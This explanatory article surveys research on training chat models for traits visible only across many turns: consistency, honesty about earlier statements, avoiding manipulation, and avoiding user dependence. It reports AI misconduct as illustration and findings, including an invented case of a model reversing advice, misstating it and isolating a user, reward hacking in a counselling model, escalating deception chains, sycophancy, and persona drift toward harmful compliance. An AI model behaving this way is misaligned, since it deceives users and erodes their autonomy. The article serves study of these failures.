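# Training AI models for traits that only appear across many interactions

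## What are these traits, and how are chat models trained?

A chat model is a language model trained to hold a conversation. Much of that training consists of scoring single replies and adjusting the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. But some of the traits people want from a chat model only appear across many replies. Nobody can tell from one reply whether a model will give the same advice next week, whether it is truthful about the advice it gave last week, or whether its users slowly lose the habit of deciding things for themselves. Researchers on multi-turn training ask whether training can produce these traits, and what it would have to score to do so.

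An invented case shows the difficulty. Ana has quarrelled with her brother over their father's care, and she asks a chat model what to do. The model suggests phoning her brother soon and lists some ways to begin. Four days later, in a new session, she says she dreads the call. The model replies that there is no rush and offers to help her write a message instead. When she pastes in her brother's curt answer, the model says that a little distance can be healthy. In a fourth session, she asks what it has advised from the start, and it answers that it has always encouraged her to take the space she needs. A month later, she still hasn't spoken to her brother, and she checks every text to her family with the model before sending it.

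A sensible rater who saw only one of these sessions would probably approve the model's reply. Reading them all in order shows that the model reversed its advice mainly because Ana was reluctant, and that it gave a false account of that advice. It also drew her away from her brother without ever openly arguing for it, and she no longer writes to her family without help.

### The four traits

Consistency means that a model keeps the same values throughout, and the same judgements unless the facts change. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, calls for a character that stays fundamentally stable across creative writing, technical work and painful personal conversations, while the tone adapts to each. OpenAI's equivalent for ChatGPT, the *Model Spec* (2025), has a narrower rule that the model should not change its stance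 solely to agree with the user. A consistent model can therefore lower its estimate of a flat's value on learning that the roof leaks, but would not raise it because the seller sounds disappointed. Researchers use the word drift for a change of behaviour or position that builds up over a conversation without a good reason, and sycophancy for agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

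Honesty about past statements means that a model tells the truth about what it said earlier. Suppose a model recommends the 7:40 train, and the user later asks which train it recommended. The honest answer is the 7:40. The model fails if it denies this, or if it apologises for recommending the 8:40 because the user insists that it did. Askell and Carlsmith's standard rules out both, since they want Claude to assert sincerely only what it believes and never to create "false impressions of itself or the world". They exempt role-play and persuasive essays written on request, because both sides know that such text is not a first-person claim. OpenAI likewise asks the model to be forthright about its knowledge, confidence, capabilities and actions. If the model can no longer see the earlier exchange, the honest reply is to say so.

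Askell and Carlsmith define manipulation as an attempt to influence someone's beliefs or actions by "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Legitimate means include evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. Manipulation spread over many conversations can consist entirely of true statements. For example, a user might weigh two job offers across six sessions, and in each one the model mentions the long hours at the first firm but never the equally long hours at the second. Askell and Carlsmith count selective emphasis as a way of deceiving, so their standard covers this case, but the word "attempt" makes it hard to measure. An observer can count the one-sided remarks and record what the user then did, but it is much harder to tell from a transcript whether the model was trying to influence the user, and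 a model might fall into this pattern only because training rewarded it.

The fourth trait is avoiding gradual dependence, meaning reliance that harms a person's functioning, skills or relationships, or that causes distress when the model is unavailable. Heavy use alone does not count. An accountant may use a model all day without harm, but a student who used to write essays and now cannot begin a paragraph without help has become dependent, even with far fewer hours of use. Askell and Carlsmith accept reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, giving code to someone who has no wish to learn to write it does no harm, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Askell and Carlsmith want it to provide that support while showing that it cares about the person's other sources of support.

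OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Its *Model Release Notes* record that in October 2025 it added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or to emotional reliance on the assistant. The section is at the "root" level, so neither developers nor users can switch it off, whereas explicit instructions can override OpenAI's default against lying. OpenAI has also stated that it intends to optimise replies for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The qualifier "non-beneficial" is sensible but hard to train on, because measuring time on site does not show whether the user benefited from it.

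### From raw text to a chat model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company used publicly available web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge and the ability to continue any kind of writing, such as a flatterer's letters or a doctor's notes, but it does not determine which kind of writer the finished model will resemble.

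In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example conversations with good replies and train the model to predict those replies, so that it learns to take only the assistant's part in a dialogue. Examples show what a good reply looks like, but they are less useful for teaching the model which of two decent replies is better, so developers use comparisons for that.

In a preference comparison, a rater reads a conversation up to the user's latest message and picks the better of two candidate replies. Anthropic hires crowd workers through data-work platforms to make these choices, among other tasks. Human raters cannot read every reply a model produces in training, so developers use their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives a numerical score to a reply in a given conversation. It is trained so that the gap between two replies' scores predicts how likely a rater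 is to prefer the first to the second, with equal scores meaning that either choice is equally likely. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chat model directly on the same comparisons.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies and training makes the better-scored ones more likely. Four terms from this field recur in the research. The *policy* is the chat model seen as a rule for choosing a reply given the conversation so far. The *reward* is the score that training tries to raise. The *advantage* is how much better a reply did than the average alternative. If the policy writes four replies to the same message and they score 5, 5, 6 and 8, the average is 6, and only the last has a positive advantage, of 2. Training makes replies like it more likely and makes the two that scored 5 less likely. A fault shared equally by all four replies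 doesn't change their advantages, so if every reply flatters the user a little, this comparison does nothing to discourage flattery. The *horizon* is how far into the future the reward counts consequences. When each reply is scored as soon as it appears, the horizon is a single step.

Developers usually penalize the policy for moving far from the starting model, which limits how much the policy can exploit errors in the reward model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

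Developers can use AI-generated feedback in place of human labels, as the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes. The best-known example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, in which a model criticises and ranks replies using written principles. When Anthropic published the current constitution in January 2026, it explained that Claude uses the document to construct training data, including conversations where the constitution might be relevant, replies in line with its values, and rankings of possible replies. In practice, developers mix human and AI-generated data. For conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic defines an appropriate reply using both human preference data and data generated from its own thinking about Claude's ideal character.

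For these traits, a written standard has the advantage that it can explicitly mention reliance, which crowd workers may never think about when they pick the reply they like better. But the model that applies the standard still ranks only the text its developers give it. Given only the fourth of Ana's sessions, neither the ranking model nor a human rater could tell that the chat model's account of its earlier advice was false.

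### What the model carries from turn to turn

At each turn of a conversation, the application sends the chat model a list of messages, each labelled with its source, and the model produces the next message. Unlike a person, the model keeps no running memory of the conversation. In the format OpenAI describes, system messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person typing, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from programs such as a web search. The user typically sees only some of these.

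The record of a conversation that a model sees can be incomplete or wrong. OpenAI explains that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the application cuts it down, keeping the newest and most relevant parts. The user may not know that this has happened, or which parts the model can still see. The record can also be wrong because developers may send "assistant" messages that no model generated. So a model's evidence about what it said earlier is whatever the transcript attributes to it. A model that denies a remark that is still in the transcript has misreported its record, but if the remark has been cut, its mistake is giving any confident answer.

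A new session usually starts without the transcript of earlier ones. Training produces a fixed set of numbers, called weights, and ordinary use does not change them, so the model in Ana's fourth session has learned nothing from the first three. Many products compensate with a memory feature, which stores notes about the user or passages from old conversations and inserts some of them into the input of a new session. The notes are text like any other input, and they leave things out. In Ana's case, a note such as "prefers some distance from her brother", which omits the original advice to phone him, would be enough to produce the false answer in the fourth session.

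The weights do change when the company replaces the model, which can happen partway through a conversation. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4 models. A user who then returned to an old GPT-5.1 conversation was talking to a different model, with the old model's replies still in the transcript.

Between such replacements, changes that build up over weeks are in the stored notes and in the user. Dependence is the clearest case, since a person's habits may change a good deal between the first day and the fortieth while the model's weights stay the same.

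### Scoring one reply, or a conversation the model helped to produce

Because the model's input is only a transcript, developers can train it on conversations it never had. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual shortcut, which is to take a recorded dialogue, treat everything up to the user's last message as fixed context, and train only the final reply. Existing single-reply methods can do this without modification. The rater or reward model also receives the earlier turns, so it can give a lower score to a final reply that contradicts them.

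When a model trains on existing transcripts, another model or a person wrote the assistant's earlier replies. In use, the model's twentieth reply follows nineteen of its own, with their habits and mistakes, and training may never have shown it a history like that. Statisticians call this mismatch between training data and the conditions of use covariate shift. Gao and colleagues propose having the current version of the model conduct whole conversations with a second language model playing the user, and scoring each conversation once, after it ends. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed a 70-billion-parameter model from the same Llama 3 family in long dialogues. The evaluation used a simulated user and GPT-4 as the judge, and its result is evidence about the general quality of long conversations, but not about honesty or dependence.

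Anthropic's tests of its late-2025 models show that a model can score very differently on single messages and in multi-turn conversations. For single messages that posed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time and the older Opus 4.1 97.2%. In multi-turn conversations on the same subject, the figures were 86% and 56%, a 30-point gap that was barely visible in the models' single replies. Some of the drop may come from harder material, because the conversations were not longer versions of the single-message scenarios.

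Anthropic also had the models take over conversations that older Claude models had begun, some of which those models had handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time in conversations about suicide and self-harm. On sycophancy, it corrected course in only 10% of cases, even though it had scored far better than Opus 4.1 in simulated conversations where it wrote all its own replies. Anthropic attributes the low figure to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It also notes that recovery is harder in general because the model takes the earlier dialogue for its own and tends to stay consistent with it. A model that does well when it writes all its own replies may therefore still fail to recover from a bad history, and testing it on bad histories does not measure how often it would produce one.

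Scoring whole conversations also lets a rater see what each reply led to. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) train on preferences between two complete conversations, because the worth of a reply often depends on what comes after it. A chatbot that lacks the information to answer well might do better to ask the user a question, but they point out that a rater can hardly tell whether asking was better than answering without seeing what the user replied and what the chatbot then did with it. In their terms, single-reply training has a horizon of one, and a preference between conversations extends the horizon to the last turn. However, one verdict on twenty replies is a vaguer training signal because it doesn't show which of them earned it, and working that out is a separate technical problem.

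Even this longer horizon normally ends with the session. Each of Ana's four sessions could have scored well as a complete conversation. Her silence towards her brother came later, outside any transcript a reward model would have received.

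## What can a rating of a single reply show?

A rating can only penalise a fault that the rater notices, and some faults take far more evidence to notice than others. A rater can spot a false statement about an earlier reply by reading the transcript. Steady pressure becomes visible only over many turns, and someone has to compare two users' conversations to notice that the model told them opposite things. Detecting dependence requires checking what a user can still do alone some weeks later. Per-response feedback, which scores one reply with the conversation so far in view, works well for faults in the transcript and less well the further the evidence is from the reply.

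### What the rater would have to see

If a model recommends a train and later misreports which one it recommended, the rater can see both statements. Ratings of single replies can therefore, in principle, train a model not to contradict or misreport its earlier statements, as long as those statements are still in the transcript.

Patterns across many replies are harder to judge by rating a single reply. Suppose a model mentions the long hours at one firm in every session but never mentions the equally long hours at the other. Each omission is defensible because no reply can mention everything. A rater who reads the earlier replies may notice the slant by the sixth, but both candidates for the sixth reply follow the same five slanted ones. The rater can reward the candidate that mentions the other firm's hours, but cannot lower the scores already given to the earlier replies.

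Researchers who evaluate dialogue systems encountered a mild form of this problem years ago. *Spot The Bot* (2020) notes that a system that keeps repeating its answers can score high on single turns but low on the whole conversation. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) compares two methods, rating each response and rating the whole dialogue.

Training can also create such patterns. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to act as a clinical counsellor. A reward model based on the preferences of clinical psychologists scored its replies one at a time. At the start almost no replies opened with "Okay", and by the end about 60% did. One such opening is harmless, but a counsellor who begins most replies that way sounds like a machine. The reward model's scores kept rising,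 while results on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.39. Marks for natural, unformulaic language fell the most.

Deception can build up in the same way. In *LH-Deception* (2025), Xu, Zhang and colleagues had 11 models do simulated consulting work, a series of 14 tasks in which later ones depended on earlier ones. A second agent supervised, and random setbacks such as missing survey data added pressure. An auditor then reviewed every step alongside the full history and found what Xu and colleagues call chains of deception, sequences of escalating misstatements detectable only in the longer context. They also report that models that look honest on short tests can deceive substantially in this setting. But the setting adds pressure as well as length, so the comparison doesn't show how much reading more of the history helps an auditor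 by itself.

Some faults cannot be detected even from a complete transcript of one conversation. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested models on 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had cleared the original poster in every case. The models received both the original post and a version told from the other party's side. DeepSeek's model cleared both parties in 43% of pairs through the consumer website and in 82.3% through the programming interface. Because the models had to give a one-word verdict, they could not point out that they had only one side of the story, so these figures may overstate how often this happens in ordinary conversation. Still, a rater who reads one slanted account may well agree with the verdict, and would have no way of knowing that the model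 had also cleared the other party.

A developer who has both versions can compare the answers automatically. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) does this with 1,591 pairs at successive stages of training. But a rater who sees only one of the two conversations couldn't give a score based on that comparison.

Dependence is the hardest to detect from a single reply. Someone who can no longer write to her family without a model's help sends the same requests as someone who just finds the help convenient, and a good draft is a good answer to both. The difference appears when the model is unavailable and there is no reply to rate.

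### When the best reply makes the best conversation

There is an exact condition under which scoring one reply at a time is enough. Write *s* for the conversation so far and *a* for a candidate reply. The reply earns some immediate reward, r(*s*, *a*), which is what a rater supplies by judging it as it stands. Reinforcement learning also uses a longer-sighted score, the Q-function:

Q(*s*, *a*) is the immediate reward, r(*s*, *a*), plus the expected reward from all later turns if the model gives reply *a* in state *s* and then follows its current policy.

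*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) applies a classical theorem about this score to chat models. If, after every possible history, a new policy's replies have at least as high an average Q as the old policy's, then the new policy's whole conversations are at least as good on average, wherever they start. The proof changes one reply at a time. If the new policy writes only the first reply and the old policy writes the rest, the conversation is no worse on average, by assumption. Having the new policy also write the second reply doesn't lower the average either, and the same holds for each later reply until the new policy writes them all.

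The theorem guarantees an improvement, but not the best possible conversation. For that, the later turns in the formula must also be the best available. The resulting score is usually written Q\*, and a model that always picks the reply with the highest Q\* is optimal. So picking the best-scored reply to each history is guaranteed to give the best conversation only if the score includes the reply's effect on later turns. Picking by r alone can also give the best conversation, either because the reply has no later effects or because the most pleasing reply happens to lead to the best continuation.

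The benefit of accounting for later turns varies by task. Jiang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on six simulated negotiations, once with a learned estimate of Q and once treating every turn as a separate problem. On a task about dividing books, hats and balls, the model scored 0.52 before training, 0.58 with turn-by-turn training and 0.70 with Q. In a job negotiation over five issues, the turn-by-turn version scored 0.28 and the Q version 0.35. But the scores were almost equal, at 0.54 and 0.55, when the model was selling an item and only the price was at stake, and the turn-by-turn version did slightly better in a negotiation over camping supplies. The reward in all six was the quality of the deal, so the results show how ignoring later turns affects deals, but not how it affects honesty or dependence.

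### Doing the task or teaching it

Suppose the treasurer of a small club brings a budget to a model in each of five sessions. He rates a session 0.9 if the model does the budget for him and 0.7 if it coaches him through the work, because coaching takes longer and he wanted a finished budget. But only coaching leaves him able to do the next budget alone.

Doing the task earns 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 in ratings, and coaching earns 5 × 0.7 = 3.5. Coaching is therefore better only if the final outcome, that he can manage alone, is worth more than 1.0 on the same scale. Whether it is depends on his situation. A treasurer who will hold the post for ten years has good reason to learn, but someone filling in until June may reasonably want the budget done for him.

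Training on the session ratings does not involve this comparison. Doing the task is rated 0.2 higher than coaching in every session, so it always has the higher advantage, and this would still be true if the skill were worth 100. Collecting more ratings would only make the estimates of 0.9 and 0.7 more precise.

Adding a bonus of a little over 0.2 to each coaching reply would not fix this, because the first coaching reply deserves its bonus only if the model goes on coaching. Suppose the skill is worth 1.5 and takes all five sessions to acquire. If the model coaches once and then does the work four times, the total is 0.7 + 3.6 = 4.3. That is less than the 4.5 for doing the work in all five sessions, and the treasurer has learned nothing he can use. The correct score for the first coaching reply therefore depends on the model's later behaviour, which training keeps changing.

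Repeated rounds of training could in theory solve this by working backwards from the last session. After four coached sessions, coaching in the fifth earns 0.7 + 1.5 = 2.2, while doing the task earns 0.9. Once the model has learned to coach in the fifth session, coaching in the fourth becomes worthwhile too, and so on back to the first. However, a model that always does the task never produces a history of four coached sessions, so it couldn't learn from its own conversations to coach in the fifth.

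### Histories that another model wrote

The theorem requires better replies after every possible history, but training on recorded conversations covers only histories that somebody else produced. Gao and colleagues link this covariate shift to two weaknesses that other researchers have observed in language models: failing to ask for missing information and failing to correct their own mistakes in mathematical reasoning.

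The mismatch can grow quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a model makes a mistake in 5% of its replies. The chance that at least one of its first nineteen replies contains a mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. If a more careful assistant wrote the training transcripts, perhaps only 10% of them contain a mistake. Even if every rating in the data were correct, the model would have had little practice at answering a user it has already misinformed, which is the situation it will usually be in by its twentieth reply.

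Training on the model's own conversations, as Gao and colleagues do with REFUEL, means that replies are scored after histories the model itself produced, but the scores may still be wrong. In the main counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues, the histories came from a dataset, so the reward model never scored a conversation in which this counsellor had opened reply after reply with "Okay". They then ran a version in which the model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each reply with the model's earlier ones included, so it could have penalised repetition. The MindEval results again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and some of the same habits returned, such as stacking several questions in one reply. Four replies give little evidence of a habit, and the comparisons used to train the reward model may not have taught it to penalise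 repetition.

### Ratings that look ahead

A rating of a single reply can contain information about the reply's later effects. The immediate reward and the Q-function each assign one number to a reply, and a rater can give the Q-function's number, which includes the rewards expected later. Similarly, a chess coach who marks a single move as a blunder is judging it by the moves that could follow.

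Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, build a formal argument on this idea. They describe two short paths towards a goal, each costing one point per step for two steps. One is on the best route and the other is not. Most people would prefer the first, they suspect, even though the totals are equal, because people also consider where a path leads. If raters compare replies in this way, the reward model learns the optimal advantage:

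A\*(*s*, *a*) = Q\*(*s*, *a*) − V\*(*s*),

where V\*(*s*) is the value of continuing in the best possible way. The best reply has an optimal advantage of zero and every worse reply a negative one. Picking the highest-scored reply at each turn is then optimal, because the raters have already done the looking ahead.

Knox and colleagues apply this to ChatGPT and similar systems, whose developers trained them as if each turn were a separate problem, giving future rewards no weight. They call that choice unexplained but argue that it does no harm if the preferences are far-sighted, because the same program then learns the right function, even though it is mislabeled as reward. Their earlier paper, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), proves that with unlimited data, far-sighted preferences identify the optimal policies, while preferences based only on the reward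 within each segment may fail to.

The argument depends on whether raters look ahead. Knox and colleagues' experiments use small grid worlds, where the best route can be calculated exactly. The best reply in a conversation is harder to work out, and raters may not look ahead. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that chat models seldom ask what an ambiguous request means because raters who see only the conversation so far prefer a complete but presumptuous answer. They therefore had several simulated users, each with a different meaning in mind, answer the clarifying question, and preferred whichever first reply led more of them to the right answer, with ties going to the direct answer. Training on these labels improved F1, a standard measure of answer accuracy, by 4–5% over labels based only on the earlier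 context. So a label on a single reply can reflect its later effects, at least those in the next exchange.

Telling the rater to think ahead also helps, though less than showing it whole conversations. Shani and colleagues tested this with a simulated teacher and student. A language model compared pairs of possible next replies by their effect on the overall conversation, and a teacher trained on its choices beat one with only supervised fine-tuning in 84% of comparisons. But teachers trained on judgements of complete conversations beat that teacher in 60–65% of comparisons. Playing out both replies to the end of the conversation before choosing between them worked no better than the instruction to think ahead. Shani and colleagues' explanation, which also applies to the treasurer, is that an estimate of what follows a reply is based on how the model currently behaves, so it becomes biased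 as training changes that behaviour.

Forecasts can also be explicit. In *Prompt Reinforcing for Long-term Planning of Large Language Models*, Lin, Lubis and colleagues (2025) have a language model predict after each turn how the user will feel next and whether the dialogue will succeed. They use these predictions to rewrite the chat model's instructions without changing its weights. On database queries that a user reveals piece by piece, average accuracy rose from 0.333 to 0.408, compared with 0.388 using feedback written after the conversation ended. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose adding an overseer's estimate of future usefulness to the immediate reward.

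A written standard can supply some of the foresight a rater needs. To stop the counsellor's habits, Baldo and colleagues had another model read 32 replies at a time, drawn from many conversations, and write a penalty for any suspicious pattern. A judge then applied the penalties to single replies, and the MindEval result at the end of training was 3.84 instead of 3.39. A score for one reply can account for a pattern only after someone has found and described it, so "Okay" kept spreading until there was a penalty for it.

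A standard for the treasurer's case would need to contain much more. To score the first coaching reply correctly, a rater would have to know whether the treasurer will come back four more times, whether he wants to learn, how much five lessons would teach him, and whether the model will keep coaching. The rater would also need to know what the skill is worth to him compared with having the budget finished tonight. The model could ask him about some of this, and a rule such as "coach people who say they want to learn" covers the clearest cases. But a rater can only guess how much people learn from five coached sessions, or lose when a model does the work for them, until somebody follows the users to find out.

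## Do traits trained on single replies last through a long conversation?

Experiments give good evidence that traits trained on single replies carry over to new topics, but much weaker evidence that they last through long conversations. If the training gives a model a general habit, such as telling people the truth even when it disappoints them, the habit should appear at turn forty as it does at turn one. Raters then might not need to forecast what a reply will lead to, and developers could leave long conversations unscored.

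### Training a character

Character training shapes a model's manner and apparent values rather than its skill at particular tasks. AI companies do it but don't publish their full methods. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open recipe and applied it to three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They gave each model 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one, and one that hides harm in helpful-looking advice.

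The recipe starts with a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A separate teacher model reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The model in training answers the same prompts without the constitution. It then trains directly on the pairs of answers, with the teacher's answer marked as the better one. Up to this point, most of the training material resembles that of ordinary single-reply training.

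In the last stage, the model writes its own training data. It produces 10,000 answers to prompts that ask it to reflect on itself, such as by writing a long encyclopedia-style biography of itself, and 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which it writes both sides.

The training seems to have changed the models' general disposition. Maiya and colleagues had the models choose which of two traits to adopt, using many pairs drawn from about 150 traits. The trained models chose the desired traits more often. They also avoided the opposite traits, although the constitutions focus on desired behaviour. When told to drop any role-play and answer naturally, the trained models mostly kept their characters, and did so better than models given a character by a prompt alone.

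*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) trained a model to show a persona in one subject and counted how often the persona appeared in others. The rate of sycophancy in an untrained subject roughly matched the rate in the trained one. A developer who rewards flattery about cooking should therefore expect flattery about plumbing as well.

Neither result concerns long conversations. Maiya and colleagues' only multi-turn test has one follow-up. The original, untrained model writes the first reply in its usual helpful manner, the user says "Tell me more", and the trained model answers. The test measures how well a classifier can identify the character from this second reply. For models trained only on the comparisons, the classifier's F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma. For models also trained on the self-written data, the scores were 0.95,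 0.86 and 0.95.

A single out-of-character reply in the transcript made some models return to their old manner, and training on the self-written data made them more resistant to this effect. Those data included ten-turn conversations, so the full training method wasn't purely single-reply training. Maiya and colleagues don't establish which part of the data produced the gain.

### The same request, alone and after other turns

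A test of whether a model gets worse as a conversation grows has to give it the same task both alone and at the end of a conversation. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) does this with AlpacaEval, a widely used set of single requests, by adding related questions and answers before each request, up to eight user messages in all. For example, a user first asks about memorable game-winning plays in sport and then asks the model to describe one as a commentator would. The last request makes sense by itself, so the model could ignore the earlier messages without losing anything it needs.

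A language model judge compares the replies with two sets of replies to the bare requests, GPT-4's and the tested model's own. In the second comparison, a win rate below 50% means the earlier turns made the model's replies worse. GPT-5 Chat won 40.2% of these comparisons, GPT-5.2 won 47.6%, and the open model Olmo 3.1 32B won 34.0%. Qwen 3 8B won 53.2%, so the decline isn't inevitable, even in a small model.

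Graf and colleagues then added multi-turn conversations to the training of Olmo 3 7B, a smaller model in the same family as Olmo 3.1. They took single prompts from real users, used GPT-4.1 to write paraphrases or related questions as earlier turns, and used stronger models to generate the replies. The table shows win rates in percent, followed by scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and MMLU, which tests knowledge.

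| Training of Olmo 3 7B | Against GPT-4, with earlier turns | Against GPT-4, request alone | Against its own single-turn replies | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 10.0 | 23.9 | 30.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| Fine-tuned, plus 10,000 multi-turn conversations | 24.1 | 25.1 | 42.9 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| Preference-tuned, single-turn data only | 37.4 | 42.8 | 35.0 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| Preference-tuned, plus 10,000 multi-turn conversations | 39.1 | 43.8 | 41.2 | 81.5 | 68.3 |

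In fine-tuning, the added conversations narrowed the gap between the two settings from 13.9 points to 1.0, but lowered scores on each of the other tests by about five points. In preference tuning, the gain was smaller and the other scores fell only slightly. Graf and colleagues also found that the win rate against GPT-4 fell as the conversation got longer, and that multi-turn training raised it at every turn and made the decline less steep.

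To see how much of this gain came from the extra turns, Graf and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a similar set of 10,000 conversations, once in full and once cut to the first message and reply. Against its own single-turn replies, the model's win rate rose from 30.1% to 41.9% with the full conversations and to 40.2% with the cut ones. Against GPT-4, it rose from 10.0% to 20.7% with the full conversations and to 16.9% with the cut ones. Most of the benefit came from having more good chat data of any length, which supports the view that single-reply training carries over. The longer conversations still helped, though two turns did about as well as eight.

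These figures measure which answer a judge prefers. A model could maintain the quality of its answers through eight turns and still reverse its advice or slowly become more flattering.

### How far and why behaviour drifts

Short tests can understate how much training methods differ in role-play. *OSPD* (2026) reports how well models kept to an assigned character in dialogues of 10 and 60 turns. At 10 turns, a model trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning scored 82.0, one trained with multi-turn reinforcement learning scored 86.0, and one trained on its own 40-turn dialogues scored 88.2. At 60 turns, the same models scored 60.0, 74.0 and 83.0, so the gap between the first and the last grew from about 6 points to 23. According to *OSPD*, a model that practises on its own long dialogues learns to recover from small lapses before they compound, which fits the argument about covariate shift.

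Researchers first measured this kind of drift in models that are now old. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) reports that when LLaMA-2-70B talked to a copy of itself, it moved well away from its instructions within eight rounds. The paper proposes declining attention as the cause. To produce each piece of text, a model combines information from everything earlier in its input, and attention weights that add up to 1 set how much each part contributes. In the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the share going to the opening instructions dropped sharply at each new turn and stayed roughly level within a turn.

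A simple calculation shows why. If a model spread its attention evenly, an instruction of 200 tokens (short pieces of text) would receive 20% of it in a conversation of 1,000 tokens and 1% in a conversation of 20,000. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) derives this decline, which is proportional to 1/*t* for a conversation of *t* tokens, and reports a causal experiment that also points to attention. However, the paper cautions that attention weights don't directly measure influence, because some tokens attract a lot of attention without carrying any content from the instructions, and an instruction with a small share may still leave a usable trace in the network's internal state.

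Dilution affects whatever is written in the transcript. A trait trained into the weights isn't part of the transcript, so a growing conversation can't dilute it in the same way. The trait may even have more influence as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes 2024 work by Yan and colleagues in which models gradually lost track of constraints set by the user and went back to their default way of responding. If this were the only cause of drift, character training would be a good remedy for it, although bad defaults would return as reliably as good ones.

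Imitation is harder to train away because pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the same manner. Two small examples are the "Tell me more" test and the trouble Claude Opus 4.5 had correcting sycophantic conversations that older models had begun. When two models talk, one may start to mirror the other's language and opinions, which researchers call echoing. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) measured the resulting drift by asking a simulated client the same questions about its concerns, feelings and motives before and during the conversation, then comparing the answers numerically.

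The researchers then relabeled the history so that each model saw every earlier message marked as its own or its partner's, without changing the wording or order. Drift fell in all three models they tried, and human checkers found no echoing. Some of what looks like a weak character may therefore be confusion about who said what.

Newer models drift as well, though unevenly. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from 10 organisations, placing each in a long coding session and comparing it with the same model after filler text. Some models changed almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. The changes were mostly in tone and in how the models described themselves. Replacing the older part of the session with a summary shortened the context but did not reliably undo the drift, which is evidence against dilution being the whole explanation. Inserting a single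 passage that anchored the model to the assistant's usual manner largely undid the drift. But the models were continuing sessions that another model had written, so the experiment does not show how far each would drift in a session of its own.

### Moving away from the assistant

A more general explanation of drift is that a language model can play many characters besides the helpful assistant. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) takes up an argument that developers never fully specify the assistant character, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training data. On this account, a long conversation can lead the model into a different character.

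Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this movement inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and again as its normal self. While a model writes, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations for the normal answers and subtracted the average for the role-played ones. The result is a direction in activation space, which they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how assistant-like the model is at that moment.

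Three other models, one at a time, then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with coding and writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user. They moved most after messages in which the user disclosed emotional vulnerability, pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, or asked it to write in a particular voice.

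This movement depends more on the user's latest message, and less on the length of the conversation, than the word "drift" suggests. The content of that message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply landed on the axis, but for only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. In one conversation, Qwen had taken on the role of a criminal information broker, and a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back to the assistant range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. A model can therefore look stable in a long coding session but lose its character within a few messages from someone in distress, because that person keeps sending the kind of messages that hold it out of character.

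Qwen was more likely to comply with a harmful request in a second message when the first had moved it away from the assistant end (correlations of 0.39–0.52). The role also mattered, since Qwen gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an angel, although both are about equally far from the assistant. In a longer example, a simulated user grew more isolated, and Qwen promised to be with them forever without suggesting that they talk to anyone else.

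Lu and colleagues' remedy, activation capping, keeps the model from moving too far. Let *h* be the activations at one layer, *v* the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ the position along it, and τ the lowest position allowed. At every token, the method replaces *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0).

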